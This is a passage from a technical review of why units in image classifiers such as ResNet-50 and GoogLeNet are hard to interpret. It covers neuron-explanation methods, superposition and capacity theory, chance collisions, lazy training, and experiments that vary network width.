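Dataset examples, like visualisations, come from the extreme end of a unit's range. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect this end accounts for. They silenced each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image in the ImageNet validation set. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the unit most.

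| Images included, from the strongest response down | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 images (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Silencing the unit affects each of its top 15 images about nine times as much as an average image, but together those 15 account for very little of the total effect. The total counts every change as positive, whether silencing the unit helped or hurt, so some of the effect on ordinary images may be incidental disturbance. Even so, a description that fits only the top 15 images leaves most of the unit's influence unexplained.

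A unit's weaker responses can also be to a different subject from its strongest ones. Unit 136 in the last block of this ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Its top images alone would make it look like a clear detector of winter sports, but it is a mixed unit. Unit 140 responds to birds at every activation level, though the kind of bird varies with the level.

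The human tests support the same conclusion. When Zimmermann and colleagues used test photographs that produced less extreme activity, accuracy fell almost to chance for people guided by synthetic images. The researchers considered whether this change was unfair, since the new photographs might have produced a separate kind of response, but the units' activity tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top.

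Seeing what a unit does not respond to may also help. Three participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues stressed that they had relied heavily on the images that excited a unit least. Such images may be harder to use in deeper layers. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) reports that in GoogLeNet's early layers, the images that excite a unit most seem related to those that inhibit it most, but in late layers the pairing looks arbitrary.

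### Descriptions beyond a fixed list

Automatic labels can only name concepts on a fixed list, so Network Dissection matched an apparent whisker detector to cats. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) widened the range of labels by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Its program starts with single concepts and keeps the ten that best overlap with the unit's active regions. It then adds another concept to each in every possible way, keeps the best ten again, and repeats this until the formulas contain ten concepts.

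The average overlap score for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Unit 106, for example, had the label "bullring" and an overlap of 0.05. The longer formula showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields, and raised the overlap to 0.17.

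Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 of them, or 69 per cent, responded to some meaningful combination of concepts:

- 50 responded to related things, such as different kinds of tower.
- 28 responded to things with a common appearance but no obvious connection in meaning. One formula joined cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails, and the list had no entry for rails.
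- 10 responded to a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that is not blue.

The other 40 units (31 per cent) responded to at least some unrelated things. A single label would have made many of the 28 units in the second group (22 per cent of the sample) look mixed or wrong. An incomplete list can therefore explain a substantial share of the units that seem unclear, though the figure is based on two researchers' judgement of one layer.

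Even the longer formulas leave much of the units' behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest could be noise, mistakes by the units or concepts missing from the list. Their search may also miss better formulas because it keeps only a few candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) identifies this limitation and presents a search that guarantees the best result. The formulas also describe only a unit's strongest responses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended the method in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* by dividing a unit's activity into several ranges and finding a formula for each.

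Describing units in free text removes the need for a list of concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, a program that writes a short phrase for each unit. According to *DeViL* (2023), it was trained on more than 50,000 human descriptions of the image regions that excite units most, with 15 images for each unit. MILAN's descriptions are often close to what people write, but they can lose part of the meaning. For example, it described one unit as "grass" where a person had written "green animals and plants".

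CLIP-Dissect, another automatic method, uses a network trained on captioned images to match words to a unit's top 100 images. Like MILAN, it can produce a description for any unit, even one that responds to nothing in particular, so the number of units with descriptions doesn't measure how many make sense.

### Testing the descriptions

Oikarinen and Weng tested how well a description predicts a unit's activity on new images. Their own descriptions, called Linear Explanations, are weighted sums of up to ten concepts, fitted to the unit's whole range of activity. If a unit's description were 2 × "ski" + 1 × "dog", its predicted activity for an image would be twice the probability that the image shows a ski plus the probability that it shows a dog. A separate image-and-text model estimates these probabilities. They then replaced the unit's real activity with the prediction and measured how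 much of the unit's effect on the network remained.

On this test their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from describing only the top images with a single phrase. But the improvement does not mean that three times as many units make sense, because a unit that responds to both skis and dogs is still mixed even if a weighted sum of the two concepts predicts its activation well.

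The choice of measure for scoring a description of a unit matters too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures by altering a correct description in two ways. One test removed half of the images the description covered, making it too narrow. The other added as many random images as it already covered, making it too broad. A sound measure should give both altered versions a lower score, but only five of the 18 reliably did so, including correlation and the overlap score that Network Dissection uses.

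One common check is whether a description fits the images that activate a unit most. This check never detected that a description was too broad. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and cats but no other animals. All its top images show animals, so "animal" passes the check as easily as "pet". The human survey of AlexNet's units used a check of this kind, so it may have counted too many units as interpretable.

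The photograph-choosing task has a milder form of the same weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues group it with a measure that often fails to detect overly broad descriptions, especially for units that are rarely active. Someone who thinks a dog unit responds to all animals will still choose correctly between a dog and a car. A score of 80 or 90 per cent can therefore overstate how precisely people understand a unit.

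### How much remains unexplained

Photographs and longer descriptions reveal patterns that visualisations and single labels miss, while weaker responses show that some apparently clear units are mixed. Mu and Andreas found that 31 per cent of units were mixed even when described with formulas of ten concepts. This is the best available estimate of how many units remain mixed under better tools, but it is probably too low for networks as a whole, because it comes from a last convolutional layer, where AlexNet's units were easiest to describe, and considers only the strongest responses. Poor tools therefore explain part of why units resist interpretation, but a large group of mixed units still needs another explanation.

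A failed visualisation of any single unit is very weak evidence that the unit is surplus. Even AlexNet's output units, which the network needs to score its classes, often failed the test that Gale and colleagues ran with synthesised images. In the altered ResNet-50, a more extreme case, 512 units kept working normally while their visualisations showed almost the same picture.

Mu and Andreas found that their scene classifier tended to be more accurate on images that activated its better-described units, with a correlation of 0.31. This modest correlation does not show that the other units contribute nothing, because some images may be harder to classify and may also activate units that are harder to describe. In a language model that they tested in the same way, the correlation was −0.60, so performance tended to be worse when the units that were easier to describe were active.

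## What theory predicts when units are scarce and when they are plentiful

Better tools still leave many mixed units unexplained. Theorists have found several ways training can produce them. One requires a shortage of units, but others can occur even when a layer has units to spare, so an unclear unit in a wide network is not necessarily idle.

### Sharing directions in a toy network

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the shortage in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list of numbers **f**, each giving the strength of one feature. A narrow hidden layer **h** compresses the list, and an output layer tries to restore it:

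**h** = W**f**

output = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and **b** holds one constant for each output. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. Training adjusts W and **b** to make the output match the input, and errors on important features count for more.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, with two features and one hidden unit. Each feature is present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). Suppose the first feature pushes the unit up and the second pushes it down, so that h = f₁ − f₂. One output reads the positive part of h and the other reads the negative part. Both readings are exact unless the two features occur together, in which case they cancel and the network misses both, giving an error of 2. The average error is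 therefore 2p².

The alternative is to reserve the unit for the first feature and always report the second as absent, which gives an average error of p. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. If each feature occurs in a tenth of inputs, the average error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with a reserved unit.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two hidden units, and varied how often the features were absent:

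- When every feature was always present, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions and the network dropped the other three.
- When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the four most important ones formed two pairs pointing in opposite directions. The network dropped the fifth.
- At 90 per cent, all five features were represented, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

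The last two arrangements are superposition, since the layer represents more features than it has units. Many features of photographs are sparse, meaning that they are usually absent. A feature found in only one of ImageNet's thousand classes is missing from roughly 99.9 per cent of the pictures, and a detail memorised from a single photograph would be rarer still. Edges, by contrast, appear in almost every picture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes rare features as natural candidates for sharing units and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

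If so, mixed units should be more common in later layers, where features are more specific. This prediction fits the visualisations of GoogLeNet, in which units that react to unrelated things start to appear in layer 4d. It fits AlexNet less well, since raters left fewer units unexplained in the last convolutional layer than in any other.

When units are scarce, a network can also blend features in a way that later layers can't separate. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath calculated the best solution for a model with two features, one unit and no constants **b**. When both features are important and common, the best weights can both be close to 0.71. The unit then responds to either feature, so its output doesn't reveal which one is present. McGrath called this a "confused feature", and it resembles the half-formed concepts that Olah once suggested weaker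 classifiers might have.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how far a feature has to share. They define its capacity as

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The dot product W_i·W_j is zero when two directions are perpendicular and grows as they line up. The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, which means it has a whole dimension to itself. Overlap with other features lowers its capacity. The total capacity of all features cannot exceed the number of hidden units.

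In the pentagon, five directions of length 1 lie 72 degrees apart. The dot product of any one of them with itself is 1. With its two neighbours it is cos 72° = 0.309, and with the two directions further away it is cos 144° = −0.809. The squares add up to

1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5

so each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5, or 2/5. Five such features use up exactly the two dimensions available. Shi and colleagues note that no other arrangement of five directions of equal length in a plane has less overlap in total.

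Suppose the first feature points along the first unit's axis. Going round the pentagon, that unit's responses to the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The second unit's are 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95. Two unrelated features therefore excite the second unit and two others inhibit it, though both units are fully in use.

When only the first feature is present, the ReLU removes the negative readings for the two distant features, but both neighbours still have a false reading of 0.31. Setting the constants to −0.31 removes these too, but lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Such errors accumulate as features occur together more often, so sharing helps only when features are sparse.

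Scherlis and colleagues worked out how training should divide capacity in a slightly different model. Its target is a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, and the network must approximate it with fewer squaring units than there are features. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

(k − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

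The first term penalises giving a feature the wrong strength, and the second penalises overlap. The number k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature, which is large when the feature is usually zero and occasionally far from it. As k grows, the first term dominates and overlap matters less. The best solution has a threshold t, set by the number of units available:

- Features with v_i of at least t get a whole dimension.
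- Features with v_i between 2t/(k − 1) and t share.
- The network ignores the rest.

If each feature is nonzero in a fraction p of inputs, where it always has the same magnitude and is equally likely to be positive or negative, its kurtosis is 1/p. When each feature occurs in a tenth of inputs, those with importance between 0.22t and t share dimensions. When each occurs in a hundredth, the range starts at 0.02t. When each occurs in more than a third, the kurtosis is below 3 and none of them share dimensions.

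The same solution shows that widening a layer need not reduce the share of mixed units. Suppose that the importances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, without end, and that k is 10. With 100 dimensions, about 52 features get their own dimension, and about 181 others share the remaining 48. With 1,000 dimensions, about 517 features get their own, and about 1,810 share the remaining 483. Extra dimensions lower the threshold, so some features that shared dimensions get their own, and some that were left out start to share. The proportions stay the same until there are no more useful features to represent.

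If a shortage of units causes mixing, a wider layer should therefore have fewer mixed units only when the task has a limited number of useful features. Such a limit is plausible for handwritten digits but much less certain for ImageNet.

How features share units also depends on the network. In the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, features form small groups such as pairs and pentagons, and different groups do not interfere with each other. In the squaring model, all the features that share units belong to one large group. A unit in such a group could respond to so many things that it looks patternless, so a shortage of units might explain some patternless units as well as mixed ones.

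### Polysemantic units without superposition

A unit can respond to several unrelated features even when every feature has a dimension to itself. For example, a layer with two units might represent one feature along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (−0.71, 0.71). Both units respond to both features, so they are polysemantic. But the layer has no superposition, because the directions are perpendicular and each feature has a capacity of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give one feature per unit.

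Whether a unit is polysemantic therefore depends on the choice of axes. Superposition concerns the directions of the features, whose overlaps stay the same when the axes rotate. Shi and colleagues use a definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), which requires that each feature's direction overlap with at least one other's and that a single decoder be able to recover all the features to a stated accuracy. The second requirement excludes features that have merged beyond recovery. To show that a layer holds more features than units, researchers would also have to count the recoverable features, which a list of polysemantic units does not let them do.

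*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if a layer holds more features than units, some features must share units.

When a layer has enough units for all its features, whether the features line up with units depends on whether an operation such as a ReLU acts on each unit separately. Without one, the next layer can undo any rotation of the features, so training should not favor the units' own axes. Elhage and colleagues say that such an operation gives the layer a privileged basis, which they expect to encourage features to line up with units but not guarantee it. The rotation test in Network Dissection supports this for trained classifiers, so rotation alone is unlikely to explain all mixed units.

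The toy network's hidden layer has no ReLU of its own, so strictly, the model predicts that features will share directions. It is less informative about what any single unit will respond to.

### More weights than images, fewer units than features

A layer can be short of units even when the network has more weights than training images. GoogLeNet, for example, has 6.8 million weights and learned from about a million photographs. People often take this surplus of weights to mean that image classifiers have far more capacity than they need, but it bears on whether a network can memorise its training set.

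The number of weights grows much faster than the number of units. Doubling the channels in two connected layers doubles the units and quadruples the weights between them. Connecting 832 channels to another 832 takes 692,224 weights if each window covers a single position, and about 6.2 million if it covers 3 by 3 positions. A layer of 832 channels can have at most 832 mutually perpendicular directions, however many weights feed into it.

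Extra weights may even add to the crowding. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any member of a large family of simple logical tasks. Computing the answers takes many weights, even though storing them takes few dimensions. With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, a network with m units per layer can compute at most on the order of m²/log m output features. This limit grows much faster than m, so a layer could have enough weights to compute many more features than it has units. The result covers particular families of tasks and has not been shown to describe ImageNet classifiers.

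The number of features that can share a layer depends mainly on how many are active at once. If features have random directions in a layer of m units, the average squared overlap between two directions is 1/m. Reading an absent feature while k others are active then gives a typical error of about √(k/m), regardless of how many other features are inactive. On a scale where a present feature has a value of 1, a layer of 832 units would give errors of about 0.16 with 20 active features and about 0.49 with 200.

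*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes the typical case as one with far fewer active features than units, and far fewer units than features. It is hard to say whether this holds for real classifiers, because there is no agreed way to count features. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, though they admit this is slightly circular. The definition also assumes that units become clearer once there are enough of them, which the overcapacity explanation denies.

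### Mixed units by accident

Features can also share a unit by chance. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, describes how this happens in a network much like the toy model, but with at least as many hidden units as features. Each input contains one feature, and training adds a small penalty on hidden activity.

The weights start out random, so each feature is linked more strongly to one unit than to any other. Training to reproduce the feature strengthens each of its weights in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and those below it decay. As the feature becomes better represented, the threshold rises until only one weight is left. The unit that started with a small lead usually ends up representing the feature alone.

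If the same unit has the strongest initial link to both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both. With n features and m units, the chance that two given features start with the same strongest unit is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1)/2m

For 100 features and 1,000 units this is 4,950/1,000, or about 5. With 10,000 units it is about 0.5.

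Training removes some collisions. If both features push the unit in the same direction, each produces a false reading of the other, and training removes at least one of them from the unit. If they push in opposite directions, the output ReLU distinguishes them, as in the two-feature example, so both can stay. About half of all collisions are of this harmless kind, which leaves roughly n²/4m mixed units. The researchers tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. The formula predicts 64 mixed units in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest, and the counts followed the predicted trend.

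The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many mixed units chance collisions could explain. Mu and Andreas judged 31 per cent of the units they inspected in a 512-unit layer to be mixed. If that layer represented 256 features, leaving half its dimensions spare, the formula would predict 32 mixed units, or 6 per cent. Even if every collision survived, at most about 12 per cent of units would be mixed. Chance collisions come close to 31 per cent only when the layer has about as many features as units, and therefore no spare capacity.

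One reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together, and predicted that mixed units would largely disappear if features sometimes co-occurred. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely coincide. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later workshop paper by Lecomte et al., reports that noise in the units' activity can have the same effect as the penalty.

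Removing such units by widening the layer would take a very wide layer, because collisions become rare only when the number of units approaches the square of the number of features, or about a million units for 1,000 features. The researchers propose a remedy that would add fewer units, though they had not tested it. They would copy a mixed unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise and continue training, hoping that each copy would specialise in one feature.

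*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) gives another reason why features may share units even when there are enough units to keep them separate. Its example network, with 16 first-layer units, had to learn a logical formula with eight clauses. It could have used a separate unit for each clause, but after training, the clauses used overlapping sets of units. The paper's explanation is that solutions with overlap far outnumber those without it, so training is more likely to reach a solution with overlap.

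Counting shows how large the imbalance can be. If each of eight clauses used one of the 16 units at random, the chance that no two would share a unit would be about 12 per cent. With random pairs of units, it would be about one in 500,000. This kind of overlap becomes rarer as the layer widens if each clause keeps using the same number of units, but it persists if that number grows with the layer.

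### Wide networks whose units barely move

The closest theoretical match to the overcapacity explanation is lazy training, in which a very wide network learns its task although each unit hardly changes from its random starting point. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units and the output

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_j·x)

Here w_j holds the incoming weights of unit j, and a_j is its outgoing weight. All start as random numbers of ordinary size. The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output at a similar size for any network width, because the random contributions largely cancel.

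During training, the changes in different units no longer cancel, because they all push the output towards the right answer. If each unit's response changes by an amount δ, the output changes by about

m × (1/√m) × δ = √m × δ

Changing the output by 1 therefore requires a δ of only about 1/√m. With 100 units, each must change by about 0.1, and with 10,000 units, by about 0.01. In the limit of infinite width, the network can fit its training data while every unit still responds to the random pattern it started with. These units would look patternless even though they all contribute to the output.

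This result depends on the factor in front of the sum. If the factor is 1/m instead, which is known as mean-field scaling, the output changes by m × (1/m) × δ, or δ. Each unit must then change by about the same amount at any width, provided the learning rate rises to match. For deeper networks, the maximal update parametrisation sets the initial weights and learning rates layer by layer so that the units in every layer keep learning as the network widens. Width therefore makes units patternless only under some choices of initial weights and learning rates.

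Lazy training could help explain why Gilboa and Gur-Ari found single units harder to interpret in a wide layer than in a narrow one, but it cannot be the full explanation for ImageNet classifiers. Random initial weights would not produce GoogLeNet's curve detectors, whose incoming weights have a structure that researchers could read and copy by hand. In its simple form, the theory also predicts that all the units in a layer will be patternless. Real layers contain both clear and unclear units, so the theory would have to explain why only some units kept weights close to their initial values.

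### When a mixed response is useful

Mixed units may also exist because later layers need them. Neuroscientists have made this argument about brain cells that respond to combinations of conditions, a property they call mixed selectivity.

Suppose that a layer has one unit for feature A and another for feature B, and that a later unit must respond when exactly one of the two is present. The four possible cases are the corners of a square. A weighted sum with a threshold amounts to drawing a straight line across the square, and no straight line separates two opposite corners from the other two. Adding a third unit that is active only when A and B occur together solves the problem, because

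A + B − 2 × (A and B)

is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. With the first two units alone, a straight line can make 14 of the 16 possible ways of dividing the four cases. With the third unit, all 16 become possible.

Shi and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Rigotti and others applied this reasoning to recordings from the prefrontal cortex. The activity of a population of cells varied in as many independent ways as the task conditions allowed, but only after the researchers enlarged the population by resampling. A simulated population in which each cell responded to only one variable fell short of that maximum.

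Shi and colleagues also discuss a drawback of mixing. In a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma, mixing two stimuli made each one harder to recover. In their numerical comparisons, mixing impaired recovery more than halving the strength of the cells' responses did. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that require some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves. Image classification is such a task, because a classifier has to name the class but doesn't have to reproduce the picture.

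Black and colleagues note that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity", but Shi and colleagues distinguish the two. For them, a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, while mixed selectivity concerns responses to combinations of conditions. Mixed selectivity is useful when a unit's response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to each condition. A unit that simply adds its responses to cats and cars gives later layers nothing that separate cat and car units would not. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e responds to cats and cars separately, which looks more like adding than detecting a combination. Mixed selectivity would better explain a unit that responds to an object only in a certain setting.

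### Where the models depart from real classifiers

All these models make simplifying assumptions, and recent work casts doubt on several of them.

Most versions of the toy model treat features as unrelated, so any overlap between them is harmful interference. But features in photographs are often correlated, as boats are with water and wheels are with roads. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress lists of words that occur together in internet texts. When features were correlated, overlap could help, because the presence of one feature was evidence for another. Related features then formed clusters, especially in networks trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. This suggests that in image classifiers, some of the features that share a unit will be related. Such a unit might seem to partly represent a concept, whereas the original toy model would predict a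 random mixture, such as cats and cars.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. Some features share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, while others share them because the relation between the features matters, as with the days of the week. Separating the second kind into individual features would discard information that the network may use.

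The toy network only has to reproduce features it is given, but a classifier has to compute new ones. Shi and colleagues trace a dispute over whether training leads networks to use the same units for several computations. In 2025, Braun and others trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had units. In 2026, Bhagat and others showed that the training target had accidentally mixed the features together. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

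Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they raised errors to the fourth power instead, which penalises large errors more heavily, it spread its computation over all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven units, and each unit served ten to twelve features. The loss, as well as the number of units, can therefore affect whether units become mixed. Image classifiers usually train with neither loss, so these toy results do not show which pattern to expect in them.

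In both the two-feature example and *Incidental polysemanticity*, two features share a unit safely because one makes it positive and the other makes it negative. A unit in GoogLeNet cannot be negative after a ReLU, so two features that share it must both make it positive, and later layers have to use the activity of other units to tell them apart. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that context could do this if the two features never appear in the same setting, but its experiments did not test this. The estimate of n²/4m mixed units may therefore be wrong for classifiers even if chance collisions occur in them.

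The theoretical models give each feature a single direction, but Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities seem to lie in a plane or along a curve. The orientation of a curve in an image might be a similar quantity in vision. Units that each cover part of such a range could look mixed to someone searching for separate features, although one description would fit them all.

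The theories are also compatible. The same layer could have chance collisions among its common features and superposition among its rare ones. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes to a trained network's mixed units.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Some of the predictions concern the start of training, which surveys of finished networks do not examine. Lazy training predicts that a unit's final response will closely resemble its response before training. The chance-collision account predicts only that the features sharing a unit at the end were the ones most strongly linked to it at the start. Under superposition, the random initialization can influence which features share a unit, but the amount of sharing should depend on the features and the width.

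Deleting units also has different effects in each case. When two features share a unit by chance, each depends on that unit alone, so deleting it removes both. In superposition, a feature is often spread over several units, so deleting one unit weakens many features and may remove none. Under lazy training, each unit contributes very little, and the damage builds up as more units are deleted, whether or not those units look interpretable.

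| Mechanism | Wider layer | Sparser features | New random start | Deleting an unclear unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Fewer mixed units once the useful features run out; until then the share may stay the same | More sharing | Similar amount of sharing, possibly between different features | Weakens several unrelated features |
| Chance collisions | Number of mixed units falls in proportion to 1/m | More collisions survive, because features rarely coincide | Different features share | Removes all the features that share the unit |
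| Lazy training | More patternless units under some scalings, no change under others | No clear prediction | Different random responses | Very little damage from one unit, more as deletions add up |
| Mixed selectivity | No fixed trend; depends on which classes later layers must separate | Less benefit, because combinations become rare | Mixing persists, possibly in different combinations | Harms classes that depend on the combination |

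## Experiments that change the width or the task

The theories differ on what happens to units when a layer gets wider, so one test is to train the same kind of network at several widths and compare the units. Another is to keep the network the same and change its task. Researchers ran the main experiments described here between 2017 and 2021, on networks that are small by today's standards, and the results conflict. Widening made single units less clear in one study, made no consistent difference in another and produced more recognisable detectors in a third.

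### Twenty units against 2,048

Gilboa and Gur-Ari's networks with 20 and 2,048 units in the last hidden layer were both 99.0 per cent accurate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but widened every layer in proportion. The network of width 64 was 83 per cent accurate, and the one of width 2,048 was 82 per cent accurate.

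They then examined each last hidden layer with an activation atlas, which shows what combinations of units respond to:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the activity of the whole layer for each one.
2. Arrange the records on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. Divide the map into a 15 by 15 grid and average the records in each cell.
4. For each average, optimise an image until it produces a similar pattern of activity.

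For single units, they used the same optimisation but aimed for a pattern in which one randomly chosen unit is active and the rest are silent.

In the narrow MNIST network, the images for single units looked as interpretable as those in the atlas. In the wide network, the atlas still showed clear digits, but the images for single units did not. The results were the same on CIFAR-10 and on a version of MNIST with the digits shifted sideways. On the shifted digits, the narrow network reached 96.0 per cent accuracy and the wide one 96.8 per cent.

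The atlases of the wide networks also showed distinctions that are unnecessary for classifying the images and that the narrow networks seemed to have lost. On MNIST, the wide layer separated 4s with a closed top from other 4s, and 7s with a crossing line from plain ones. On CIFAR-10, it separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced.

To check that the extra information was usable, Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks to sort photographs into aquatic mammals, fish and flowers. They then froze everything except the final weights and retrained those to name the kind of animal or flower. Wider networks were hardly more accurate on the original task, but they were more accurate on the new one. In a similar test, networks first learned to tell how far a digit had been shifted and then had to name the digit. As width increased, accuracy on the new task rose steeply until the layers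 had 784 units, one for each pixel, then more slowly. Some of the benefit therefore came from avoiding layers with fewer units than the image has pixels.

Overfitting is unlikely to have made the wide network's units unclear on MNIST. Test accuracy is at least 99 per cent at either width, so training accuracy can be at most 1 percentage point higher. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence against overfitting, because the gap could be as large as 17 or 18 points and Gilboa and Gur-Ari do not report training accuracy. The wide network may have fitted its training images more closely than the narrow one without doing noticeably worse on new images.

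### How far to trust the pictures

Gilboa and Gur-Ari judged clarity by eye, on a small sample of units. They considered whether the wide network might contain a few units like the narrow network's among many others, and saw no sign of this. But a small sample could easily miss such units. If 20 of the 2,048 units were clear, a random sample of ten would include at least one only about 9 per cent of the time.

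The test may also be harder for units in a wide layer. Each atlas image is optimised to produce a pattern of activity averaged from real images, whereas a single-unit image is optimised towards a pattern in which every other unit is silent. Gilboa and Gur-Ari found that activity in their wide networks is not sparse, so many units are active at once. Real images therefore never produce anything close to the single-unit pattern, and this alone may make the optimised image look unnatural.

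The training procedure could also have affected the CIFAR-10 result. Gilboa and Gur-Ari set the learning rate to 1/n for a network of width n, so it was 32 times smaller at width 2,048 than at width 64. A small learning rate can keep a wide network's weights close to their random starting values, as in lazy training. The learning rate can't explain the MNIST result, because both MNIST networks used the same one.

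Gilboa and Gur-Ari suggest how a wide network could learn recognisable features while its units barely change. With ten classes, the class scores depend on only ten weighted sums of the layer's activity, however many units it has. Training could change those sums a lot by changing each unit slightly. The learned features would then lie along a few directions in the layer, and looking at a single unit would tell us little about them.

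### Measuring how the surplus grows

To measure surplus units, Casper and colleagues trained networks at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their standard width, on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and artificial data. At each width, they estimated how many units were prunable and how many were redundant. Accuracy stayed level or improved as the networks widened.

To estimate how many units were prunable, they silenced increasing numbers of randomly chosen units and counted how many they could silence before the predicted class changed for a fifth of the test images. To estimate how many were redundant, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most, and counted the directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation. If 30 directions are enough for a layer of 100 units, 70 units count as redundant.

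They summarise the growth of each kind by its gain g, the factor by which the number of such units increases when the width doubles. A gain of 2 means that surplus units grow exactly as fast as the layer. Suppose that 40 of a layer's 100 units are prunable:

- With a gain of 2, doubling the layer gives 80 prunable units out of 200, so the share stays at 40 per cent.
- With a gain of 2.5, it gives 100 out of 200, and the share rises to 50 per cent.

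Casper and colleagues also expect an average gain of 2 from untrained networks with random weights, so a gain above 2 suggests that training itself adds to the surplus. The number of useful units can still grow. In the second case, non-prunable units increase from 60 to 100.

The gain exceeded 2 in every case except redundancy in Inception-v3 (a successor to GoogLeNet) trained on ImageNet and prunability in ResNet56 trained on random labels. In the ImageNet networks, the number of prunable units grew much faster than the network, while the number of redundant units grew at about the same rate.

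In otherwise identical AlexNets, the size of the random starting weights affected how much of the extra width became prunable units and how much became redundant ones. A redundant unit may copy one that is easy to interpret, so spare capacity does not necessarily produce units that resist interpretation. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard precautions against overfitting, had only modest effects on the trends.

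In the random-label runs, Casper and colleagues assigned CIFAR-10 images to arbitrary classes, so a network could succeed only by memorising individual images. Networks of standard width or more fitted at least 99 per cent of their training images, yet the number of redundant units still more than doubled with each doubling of width. These networks had overfitted about as badly as a network can, so having spare units does not prevent overfitting. Memorising may use up some of the spare units, which would explain why the number of prunable units in ResNet56 did not grow faster than the network.

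### Smoothness as a stand-in for clarity

Casper and colleagues also asked whether the growing surplus made wide networks harder to interpret. They compared ResNet18 at a quarter of its standard width with ResNet18 at four times its standard width. For Inception-v3, they compared a quarter width with full width, because their computers could not train a wider version. They made a feature visualisation for each of eight random units from every layer they tested.

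They scored the images by total variation, which adds up the differences in value between neighbouring pixels, and counted a lower score as clearer. They also scored each image's frequency version, which describes the image by its component waves. They then tested statistically whether the thin network's images tended to have lower scores than the wide network's.

| Version scored | Layers where the thin network scored clearer | Layers where the wide network scored clearer | Layers with no significant difference |
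|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Frequency versions | 2 | 2 | 12 |

With 16 layers, chance alone would produce about one significant difference per row, so some of these differences are probably real. Casper and colleagues conclude that the evidence leans slightly towards thin networks but shows no consistent trend.

The differences seem to depend on depth, however. Four of the five layers where the thin network's ordinary images were scored as clearer are the last block of ResNet18 and the last three modules of Inception-v3. In those four layers, the thin networks' images had 12 to 19 per cent less total variation on average. Gilboa and Gur-Ari also found their effect near the end of the network, so the two studies' results may agree more than their conclusions do. But in the frequency versions, only the ResNet18 difference remained significant.

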